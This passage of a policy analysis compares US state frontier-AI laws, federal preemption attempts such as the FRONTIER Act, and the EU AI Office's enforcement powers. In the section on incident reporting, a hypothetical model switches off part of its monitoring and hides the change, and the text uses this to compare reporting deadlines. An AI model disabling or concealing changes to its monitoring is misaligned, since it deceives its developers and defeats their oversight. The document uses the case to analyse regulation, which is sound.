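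Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to amend it in the new year. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The legislators repealed the new article and replaced it with one based on California's. They even copied the opening declarations, including the claim that their own state was "leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research". They cut the maximum fines by 90% but kept New York's 72-hour deadline.

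Illinois drew on the California and New York laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a template common to all three states' laws. Illinois's framework requirements follow California's, while its reporting deadline, disclosure statement and higher fines for repeat violations resemble New York's.

Some developers encouraged states to copy one another's laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, though it preferred federal rules, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. OpenAI had raised concerns about SB 53, but by July 2026 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, was urging states to pass laws that "mirror one another". Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, calls this "reverse federalism" and expects it to make a single national regime easier to establish. OpenAI had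 already proposed writing the state laws into a federal framework, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* explains. A company with that aim has good reason to want similar state laws, because Congress could then adopt what they have in common instead of choosing between them.

California, New York and Illinois don't have to fear retaliation if they depart from the template, unlike the states in the theory of shared funds. Copying the template saves a legislature work and lets a governor assure developers that they face few new requirements. But if voters in one state demanded a stricter law after an accident, the other two would have no obvious way to hold that state to the common text.

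### OpenAI's framework for several governments

Similar laws let a company write one document for several governments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) serves as both its framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU's code of practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. The document doesn't mention New York or Illinois, but it would probably meet most of their requirements because both states copied California's list of subjects.

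The framework addresses cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation, such as election interference. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation, so OpenAI probably added it for the EU. Californians therefore get a slightly broader document than their law requires. One OpenAI company is still legally responsible for compliance in California and a separate Irish one for compliance in the EU.

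OpenAI (2026) kept its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. This may lead OpenAI to promise less in the document the law requires, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. OpenAI does promise not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, but it says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts, a commitment that is hard to break.

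### One incident and three clocks

The three states also share a definition of a critical safety incident, which is narrower than the name suggests. A developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights on that ground alone if nobody was hurt. But an incident can qualify without injury if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

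Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 7 June 2027, an engineer at the San Francisco company with $2 billion in revenue finds signs in the logs that the new model switched off part of its monitoring and hid the change. At 9 a.m. on Friday, investigators confirm it and conclude that the risk of catastrophe is materially higher.

In Illinois the 72 hours begin once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If Monday's logs support that belief, the company must report by 9 a.m. on Thursday, a day before the investigators finish. In New York the 72 hours run from that point "or" from a determination that an incident has occurred. The company might therefore argue that the 72 hours started on Friday, which would give it until Monday 14 June. Reporting by Thursday would be safer.

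California allows 15 days after the company discovers the incident. The law does not define "discover", as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* points out. The deadline is 22 June if discovery means the engineer finding the logs, and 26 June if it means the investigators confirming the incident. If the model had also put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, all three states would require the company to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

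The company has to notify four offices: one in California, one in New York, and both the emergency agency and the attorney general in Illinois. All four require much the same information, including the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain description. The company can therefore write one report by Thursday, send it to all four and amend it later.

Most of the remaining duplication comes afterwards, when officials in three states review the same event and may disagree about whether it qualified. If the company did not report the event to any of them, it could owe up to $1 million in each state for a first violation, or up to $3 million in total, which is 0.15% of its annual revenue.

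Large developers already send California summaries of internal risks. New York and Illinois also require these summaries, but their officials must approve any schedule other than every three months.

### How the equivalence clause works

SB 53's equivalence clause could remove some of this duplication by letting developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of California's. The Office of Emergency Services would first have to adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal standard must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and it must be about as strict as California's rule or stricter. It does not have to require a report to California.

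A developer that wants to use the federal route must then declare this to the office, after which state officials judge its incident reporting by the federal standard. The developer can withdraw its declaration. The office must revoke its regulation if the federal standard no longer meets the conditions. If a later administration weakened the standard that far, California's 15-day rule would apply again without a new vote by the state legislature.

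The office does not appear to have used the clause yet. Congress has not passed an incident-reporting law for frontier models, so the office has little to designate. However, the clause also lets it designate guidance documents, so even a voluntary federal standard might qualify.

New York's clause requires developers who use the federal route to send the state copies of their reports at the same time. California's has no such requirement, so its attorney general could punish a developer for failing to file a federal report but might never learn of the failure. Illinois's clause can cover the whole act, not just incident reporting, but the federal standard must include independent audits about as strict as the state's. A federal rule with a ten-day deadline and no audits might therefore qualify in California but not in New York or Illinois.

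None of the three clauses lets a state accept a report made under another state's law. As introduced, a separate Illinois bill would have recognised some developers that agreed to follow EU safety requirements, but SB 315 accepts only federal standards.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. If an agency bought a model under a contract that forbade the developer to disclose incidents involving it, the contract could override California's reporting rule for those incidents without any action by Congress.

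### Cities and counties

California and Illinois have limited their cities' powers over frontier AI. California's SB 53 would bar San Francisco from requiring developers to send it separate incident reports, but not from regulating how a developer's chatbot handles tenants' personal data.

Illinois makes the regulation of frontier models an exclusive power of the state, so Chicago probably could not adopt either rule if the rule were aimed at frontier models. New York's act has no clause on local rules.

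The case for overriding cities resembles the case for federal preemption. A developer would have to follow another set of rules in each city, while most of the people at risk would live elsewhere. Illinois legislators who accept this argument against Chicago need another reason to reject it when Congress uses it against their state. They could point out that a state has more money and expertise than a city, and that they replaced local rules with a state law instead of leaving no rules in place.

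### Enforcement so far

Only California's law is in force, and no penalty under it appears to be public. According to Mondaq, the Office of Emergency Services had not released its official reporting system as of February 2026 and was giving developers contact details instead. Its first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* page lists none so far. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by the start of 2029.

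California's report will contain only anonymised, aggregated information, and the public cannot obtain individual incident reports through records requests. If officials report no incidents, readers won't know whether none occurred or developers failed to report them.

Employees may be the best source of evidence. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing incident risks if they report serious dangers or violations to the attorney general. It also requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Illinois has similar protections.

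### Do three states set a national standard?

Lehane thinks matching state laws can create "a de facto national standard", and for published information they largely have. A developer is unlikely to write one framework for California and another for Texas, and anyone can read what it publishes. Other states may pass similar laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published frameworks and cites similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

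However, the laws standardise which topics a framework covers more than what it requires. Each company sets its own thresholds, so two companies could comply while accepting very different levels of risk. Pozza and colleagues call New York's law "another unique state standard", partly because of its 72-hour deadline. That seems too strong, because one prompt report can satisfy all three states. The laws could still diverge. New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation, and California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. If California raised its compute threshold and New York did not, some developers would have duties in one state but not the other.

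The states already differ on audits. An early draft of SB 53 required them from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). In September 2026 California adopted two laws that regulate AI auditors without requiring developers to hire one, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. From 2029, auditors in California must register with the state before they check compliance with state law. It is unclear whether this rule covers a San Francisco auditor checking compliance with Illinois's law. California's officials must try to limit duplication, partly by accepting earlier audits that met similar requirements, so the two systems may be compatible.

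A more basic objection is that a few states should not choose for the whole country. About a fifth of Americans live in these three states, and the rest had no vote on the laws. Lehane similarly argues that states should not make national security decisions for everyone or conduct technical reviews better left to federal experts.

The objection is fairly weak against disclosure rules. People in Texas lose little when a developer publishes its framework, and their legislators can still ask for more. They could lose out if the three states required too little and Congress then barred other states from requiring more. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes it would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). But SB 53 is a narrower version of an earlier bill that the governor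 vetoed after the technology industry objected.

The objection would be much stronger if a state gained the power to stop a model. In September Governor Gavin Newsom gave officials until 16 November to make recommendations on a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models. If California could order a developer to use such a switch, its officials might cut off a model for people in all fifty states, most of whom cannot vote in California.

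## Washington's attempts to displace state AI laws

California, New York and Illinois can set a national pattern only while federal law lets them. Since 2025, federal politicians and agencies have tried six times to limit the states' power to do this, but all three frontier laws still stand.

Half of these attempts could not have displaced a state law by themselves. Federal law overrides state law, but a president cannot make federal law by announcement. Displacing a state law requires a statute, a regulation authorised by statute, or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law.

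| Date | Attempt | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in a budget bill | Would have blocked enforcement, but the Senate removed it |
| November 2025 | Ban proposed for the annual defence bill | Would have been binding, but never became law |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | None directly; it orders lawsuits and cuts off some grants |
| March 2026 | White House legislative framework | None; it asks Congress to act |
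| July 2026 | Proposed policy statement of the Federal Trade Commission | None; it gives an agency's reading of the law |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Would be binding if Congress passed it |

### Two defeats in Congress

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the first attempt, a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). The House passed it as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. The vote is good evidence that a ban with no federal safety rules in return had little support, but weaker evidence that 99 senators cared about state authority, since senators often join the winning side once a provision is clearly lost.

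That November President Trump asked House Republicans to put a ban on state AI laws in the defence bill or pass it separately, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). Party leaders like to attach unpopular measures to the defence bill because many members think they have to pass it. This attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Jung (2026), who supports preemption, concludes in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that it will need a bipartisan compromise.

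### An order, a framework and an opinion

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. It also cut off states whose laws the Commerce Department considers "onerous" from the "non-deployment" funds in a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme, which pay for things other than building networks.

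The order binds federal employees rather than states, so California did not have to change SB 53. The task force can overturn a state law only by persuading a judge. Because there is no federal AI statute, its lawyers have to show that the state law conflicts with other federal law, such as the constitutional limits on state interference with interstate commerce. The funding condition works like the fine in the earlier game, because it makes an AI law more expensive to keep. States can argue in court that Congress, not the president, sets the conditions on federal grants. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

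The White House followed with a non-binding legislative framework on 20 March 2026. It asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" but to let states keep their general laws, zoning and rules for their own use of AI. Lennett notes that it also opposed any new federal body with power to regulate AI broadly.

On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. Broadband Breakfast reports that, under the proposal, federal rules would implicitly displace a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The main dispute is whether they conflict. Even a final policy statement would only explain how the FTC interprets the law, and a judge could interpret it differently. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the FTC that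 the agency had no authority to preempt state law. Neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling by 29 November.

### Pressure on Utah and Colorado

White House pressure may lead a state legislature to change course before any judge rules. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes direct pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah as a separate tactic from preemption and the executive order.

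Doug Fiefia, the Republican who called the states laboratories of democracy, sponsored the Utah bill, HB 286. It used the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations and would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It would also have required a child protection plan for chatbots that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House told the state Senate's majority leader in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

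The letter had no legal force, and the Utah bill may have died for other reasons, but the state's Republican senators had obvious reasons not to oppose a Republican White House. In Bednar's theory, party ties protect the states because national politicians need local ones. In Utah, those ties seem to have helped the White House instead. This adds to Huq and Clopton's account of a president who punishes the other party's states. A president can use money and lawsuits against those states, but a letter may be enough to influence states run by the president's own party.

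Despite defying the White House, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5% in a Republican primary in June, and he plans to bring the bill back in the coming session, as Keith reports. This was one district, and its voters may have had other reasons to prefer him, but the result should make state legislators a little less afraid of the next White House letter.

Colorado backed down after its law had passed. Unlike the frontier laws, its 2024 AI Act mainly covered the use of AI in important decisions about people, such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged it in court. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on notices. Broadband Breakfast reports that EPIC complained the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

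The suits probably added to the pressure on Colorado, but the order of events doesn't show that the state would otherwise have kept its original law. The federal government got much of what it wanted without a court ruling, so other states did not learn whether such a law would survive a challenge.

### The June draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Unlike the moratorium, it offered federal safety rules in exchange for preemption. It would have required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and hire federally licensed auditors every six months.

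In return, the draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that states would have kept their general laws and their authority over what happens at or after a model's deployment. The preemption and the transparency and audit duties would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them. Trahan's office said that the draft would also displace California's law on summaries of training data and part of its law on watermarks, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

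Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, objected to the draft's preemption clause. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for discussion. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it, fearing that technology companies would use the clause in court to challenge state laws well outside its intended scope. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good.

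The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed it, endorsed the revised bill after the sponsors narrowed the preemption, according to Capitol Releases. Bullock now called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", according to the same source.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The revised bill, H.R. 9925, reached the House on 23 July. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps much of the state template, including the threshold of 10^26 operations, but classifies developers differently. A developer counts as large if, over the past three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It counts as very large if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

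Large developers would have to publish a framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they had. These duties resemble those in Illinois's law. But the states list the subjects a framework must address and leave most of the content to the company, whereas a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements.

Very large developers would also have to hire a private assessor licensed by the Under Secretary. At least every six months, the assessor would report on whether the developer's precautions were adequate. This is harder to judge than whether the developer had followed its own plan. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two assessors could apply this test honestly and still disagree, since one who expected a model to speed up cancer research might accept more danger than one who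 did not.

Frontier developers of any size would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The theft of a model's weights would count even if nobody was hurt, unlike under the state laws. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day would count as a separate violation. A developer that filed a report 30 days late could owe $30 million. The start-up from the last section, with revenue of $300 million, could hide an incident without risking the states' main fines, but it would risk the federal one.

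The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, sale or internal use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, a power no state has. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals if the secretary made a fresh finding each time. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds by another route. If this had been law in June, Commerce would have had to follow the procedure before cutting off Anthropic's models, unless it gave a reason other than imminent catastrophe.

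State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and sue under the federal act. They could not sue over violations that the US attorney general was already suing over, and their own cases would pause if the US attorney general later brought one too. The federal government would take over writing the rules, while the states would keep part of the enforcement. Together with the new stopping power, this would centralise more authority over frontier models than any other federal step so far.

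### What Section 9(b) would bar

Under Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reporting. A judge could read "new" to mean obligations that a state creates after the act passes, in which case the act would preempt only later laws and leave the three frontier laws in force. Or a judge could read it to mean any obligation beyond those in the act, which would immediately preempt most of the three laws.

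The words "or enforce" favour the second reading. So does the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, which names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. But a sponsor's summary is not part of the statute, and a state defending its law would argue for the first reading.

The bill's savings clauses list what the states would keep:

- laws of general application that do not target AI developers
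- rules for businesses and people who use AI, as long as they put no duties on developers over training, evaluation or release
- laws that protect minors from harm through AI systems
- rules for the state's own purchase and use of AI

These clauses would probably have barred the public safety plan in Utah's bill but allowed the child protection plan. State protections for whistleblowers might also survive, since the three areas concern what developers disclose rather than what their employees do. That could matter a good deal, because the federal bill gives employees no channel of their own for reporting violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises this omission.

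Section 9 also affects some companies that the rest of the act does not cover. Its clause on incident reporting covers safety incidents "involving an AI model", with no minimum size. If a state required a company whose model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train to report stolen weights, Section 9(b) might forbid the requirement, even though the company would be too small for the federal reporting rule. The company would then not have to report the theft to anyone, which is hard to justify as harmonisation.

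### The move to a floor, and one audit rule under three versions

The June draft limited preemption to three years, but the July bill, as introduced, has no time limit. In December, Fiefia objected to a three-year ban because "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (quoted by Keith). His objection applies more strongly to the July bill, which would bar states until Congress changed the law.

On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would turn Section 9(b) from a ceiling on state requirements into a floor. Even a floor would displace part of California's SB 53, since the federal 72-hour deadline for incident reports would presumably replace the state's 15-day deadline. The full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast.

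Suppose California passes a stricter audit law in 2027 that requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor every six months, and requires the auditor to test the models as well as read the company's documents. The San Francisco company with $2 billion in annual revenue has earned $4 billion over three years and spent $6 billion on development, so the July bill would class it as large but not very large.

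| Version | California's audit rule | Audits the company owes each year |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | Suspended for three years, unless a court decides that it regulates deployment | Two, under federal law |
| July bill | Barred with no time limit | One, under federal law |
| November outline | Survives as more protective | Two under state law, one of which might also satisfy the federal rule |

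For this company, the July bill is weaker than the June draft because it would require half as many audits and set no date on which California's own rule could return. The sponsors narrowed the preemption, but they also limited the six-monthly reviews to the very largest companies. California could get around the July ceiling only by refusing to buy models from developers without twice-yearly audits, which the savings clauses would allow because they leave purchasing to the states. A company that sold little to the state could ignore that condition.

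### The case for one national rule

Businesses that operate in every state have to learn every state's law. Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the technology trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

About $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast. The estimate depends almost entirely on how much state laws are assumed to slow adoption, and CCIA, whose members want preemption, chose that assumption itself. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, and Wagener counted 131 enacted in 2025, so it can't be used to estimate what Congress would save by replacing three frontier laws. Those three laws do impose costs, but the costs look modest because one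 report, filed promptly, can satisfy all three states.

Obernolte and Trahan gave a better reason in June, arguing in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that "risks created by AI don't stop at state lines". A careless state endangers people elsewhere, which is an argument for a federal minimum. A state that requires more audits than Congress also protects people in other states, and burdens them little unless it delays or blocks products they want. The argument therefore supports a federal ceiling only on rules that would delay or block those products. A state power to shut down a model would have that effect, but a second annual audit probably would not.

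Keith reports that Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, warned at the December panel that inconsistent rules fall hardest on smaller businesses and might lead some services to withdraw from a state. This seems right about laws on hiring software or chatbots, where a firm of twenty people may need a lawyer for each state. But it is a poor argument for Section 9(b), because few small firms can train a model above 10^26 operations, and the savings clauses would leave in place most of the laws that small firms have to follow.

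Some supporters of preemption also fear that waiting will make it harder. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Jung warns that state laws already differ and that every new one adds to the difficulty. The three frontier laws are a partial exception because they have grown more alike, and Congress could adopt their common text more easily than if each state had started from scratch.

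### The case for state authority

States can try rules that Congress would not risk imposing on the whole country. The federal proposals are good evidence that this works. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June draft's requirements for frameworks closely track the state laws. Illinois's audits, the newest part of the state approach, do not begin until 2028, so nobody yet knows how well they work. This weakens the argument that the experiment has served its purpose and Congress should now adopt the result, because a federal ceiling on state rules in 2027 would end the trial of audits before it produced any results.

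Another argument is that states provide a backstop if federal officials stop doing their job. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act can answer that state attorneys general could still sue, but the attorneys general could enforce only the federal rules, and those rules could come to cover fewer developers. The Under Secretary may issue regulations that raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not regulations that lower them. The thresholds must still capture the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk. Yet an Under Secretary who took a relaxed view of that risk could exempt companies, and under a federal ceiling no state could apply its own rules to them.

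States have also moved faster. Three have frontier laws, while Congress has yet to pass one. But laws passed quickly can be short-lived, and Colorado replaced its AI Act two years after passing it. The bill would require the Under Secretary to review the agency's rules every year, which might eventually let the agency adjust more quickly than fifty legislatures. It would need a statute first, though, and Saxena reports that Obernolte himself calls the passage of his bills "a frustratingly slow process".

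Alan Butler, EPIC's director, proposes a compromise in which Congress would match the strongest protections in state law, and courts would set aside a state law only where it directly conflicted with the federal one. If the federal law were strong enough, states would have little reason to add to it, and companies would get most of the uniformity they want. The obstacle is that these companies also have preferences about which state's rules Congress should copy.

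### Which safeguards have held

The Senate has been the most effective safeguard for state AI laws so far. It stopped the ten-year moratorium with votes from both parties, including nearly every Republican senator. That vote is at odds with Huq and Clopton's view that party loyalty has ruined the political protection of the states. Protests also had some effect on the June draft, whose sponsors then narrowed its preemption.

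Governors have a mixed record of resisting pressure against state AI laws. The governors of New York and Illinois signed their frontier laws after the executive order had threatened states' broadband funding. Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law despite a veto request from CCIA, a trade group, though such a request is easier to refuse than one from the Justice Department. In Colorado, Governor Polis signed a bill scaling back the state's law. Courts have not yet had to rule on the administration's theory of preemption, so their role in protecting state laws remains untested.

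The elections of 3 November 2026 may have done more than any lawsuit to protect state AI laws. Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress and gained six governorships, for a total of 30 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They also won the attorney general races in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, and attorneys general would decide whether to sue under a federal act. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That figure combines worries about electricity bills with worries about frontier models, so it does not show a mandate for SB 53. Still, Trahan's change from a federal ceiling on state rules to a federal floor came 16 days after the election.

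The FRONTIER Act has made little progress. The House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues reported that Trahan was still reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

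Committees would then be more supportive of a federal floor, but it would be less certain to become law. In the new Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to join them. Republicans who want a federal ceiling will control neither chamber. Until one side persuades part of the other, the states will keep their laws and the administration will have to rely on lawsuits, grants and letters.

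## The European Union's AI Office and its member states

European governments settled the question that is holding up Congress in 2024, before any of them had a frontier law of its own to defend. They and the European Parliament adopted the AI Act, which gives the European Commission sole authority to supervise general-purpose models. Under the Act's first recital, member states also may not restrict the development, sale or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it. The states kept much of the enforcement work, but most were slow to prepare for it.

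### Models and the products built on them

The AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for AI systems, the products that companies build on those models. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for models, and national authorities enforce most of the rules for systems. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls this arrangement a hybrid.

Each country must name two kinds of authority. A notifying authority approves the independent bodies that check certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. Once a system is on the market, a market surveillance authority can demand documents, test the system and impose fines.

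Suppose a start-up in Lyon builds a tool for ranking job applicants on the San Francisco company's model. A French authority supervises the tool, and the AI Office supervises the model. If the tool seems to discriminate, the French officials may need information about the model that the start-up doesn't have. Article 75(3), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets them ask the AI Office to obtain it. The Office then has 30 days to send whatever it considers relevant, so the French investigation depends partly on the judgement of officials in Brussels.

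### The AI Board and the Scientific Panel

Member states have a say in the Office's work through the European AI Board, where each has one representative. The Board can only advise and coordinate. The Office must consult it before evaluating a model but does not need its consent.

The Board is a mixed case under Schnabel's test of who runs the meetings. The AI Office attends as an observer and provides the secretariat, but the chair comes from the member states. At its tenth meeting, on 18 November, the Board endorsed rules for electing its chair to a two-year term, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

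The Commission selects the 60 independent experts on the Scientific Panel. The panel's main power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk and should face the stricter rules. At least 31 members, a simple majority, must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

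After an alert, the Commission informs the Board and may then investigate. It does not have to, so the panel cannot delay or stop a model. An alert still puts pressure on the Commission, which would find it hard to explain ignoring one if the model later caused harm. The panel's limited access to information is a bigger weakness. If its members suspect a problem that only the developer's internal documents would reveal, they have to ask the Commission to request those documents.

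### How the Office can escalate

The San Francisco company's model used twelve times the EU's training-compute threshold. Suppose the company launches it in Europe and the AI Office comes to doubt the model's safeguards against hacking.

The Office would probably start with an informal "structured dialogue" with the company. The Commission could then use Article 91 of the AI Act to request the company's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline, and the company has to answer.

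The Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission request access through an API (a software connection to the model) or by other technical means, including source code, and appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. A regulation in force since 10 August sets out the procedure, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. CMS, a law firm, reported that the draft regulation also covered model weights and the infrastructure on which the model runs. The Office's position is much stronger than that of CAISI in the United States.

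Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can then ask the company to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal does not repeat that condition, so in an emergency the Commission might argue that it could skip the evaluation. A developer would surely contest this. The company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the case.

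Article 93 uses the word "requests", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine. The maximum under Article 101 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $2 billion, 3% is $60 million, which is 60 times the most that California could seek for one violation.

### The Code of Practice

The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but does not specify how much is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives more detail. A developer that signs the code agrees to write a safety framework that follows its outline. The AI Office can then compare the company's conduct with that framework, which is why a document like OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* matters in European law.

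The code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign at all. Meta must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

Signing a code gives a company limited protection. Recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the codes as having "limited legal effect" and states that following one does not create a presumption of compliance with the Act. The same law removed the Commission's power to approve the code through a binding act. The Commission could therefore fine a signatory that faithfully followed its own framework if that framework was too weak to meet the Act's requirements.

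The developer still writes the first draft of its own rules, as it does in California, but European officials, unlike California's, can ask whether the rules are good enough. They may find this hard to judge, since the developer usually knows more about the model than they do.

### Who can delay a release and who can end one

| Body | Before a model's launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can delay or cancel it | Can withdraw the model anywhere |
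| AI Office and Commission | Cannot require prior approval | Can require restriction, withdrawal or recall in the EU |
| AI Board | Can only advise | Can only advise |
| Scientific Panel | Can only warn | Can only warn |
| National authorities | No power over the model | No power over the model, but can act against systems they supervise |

After a launch, weeks of letters and testing may pass before the Commission restricts anything. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* reports that the draft regulation on proceedings provided for interim measures in urgent cases. These measures could shorten the wait.

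European authorities do control the launch of a few systems. Some high-risk systems need an outside assessment before they go on sale, and the Omnibus made the AI Office responsible for those assessments for the systems it supervises. These will mostly be biometric systems, such as facial recognition software, because national authorities still supervise most systems in regulated products. The Office must delegate the checks to independent bodies that national authorities have approved. A failed check could delay a facial recognition product from the San Francisco company, but the underlying model could still go on sale.

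### What the Omnibus moved to Brussels

The Commission proposed the Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, in November 2025. Parliament adopted it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, and it took effect on 27 July 2026. It gives the AI Office exclusive authority over two groups of systems:

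- those built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model, or by another company in the same corporate group
- those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, as defined in the EU's Digital Services Act

The first change builds on the original Act, which already let the Office supervise systems whose provider had also made the model. The Omnibus made that authority exclusive and extended it to sister companies. The change for platforms departs further from the original division of authority.

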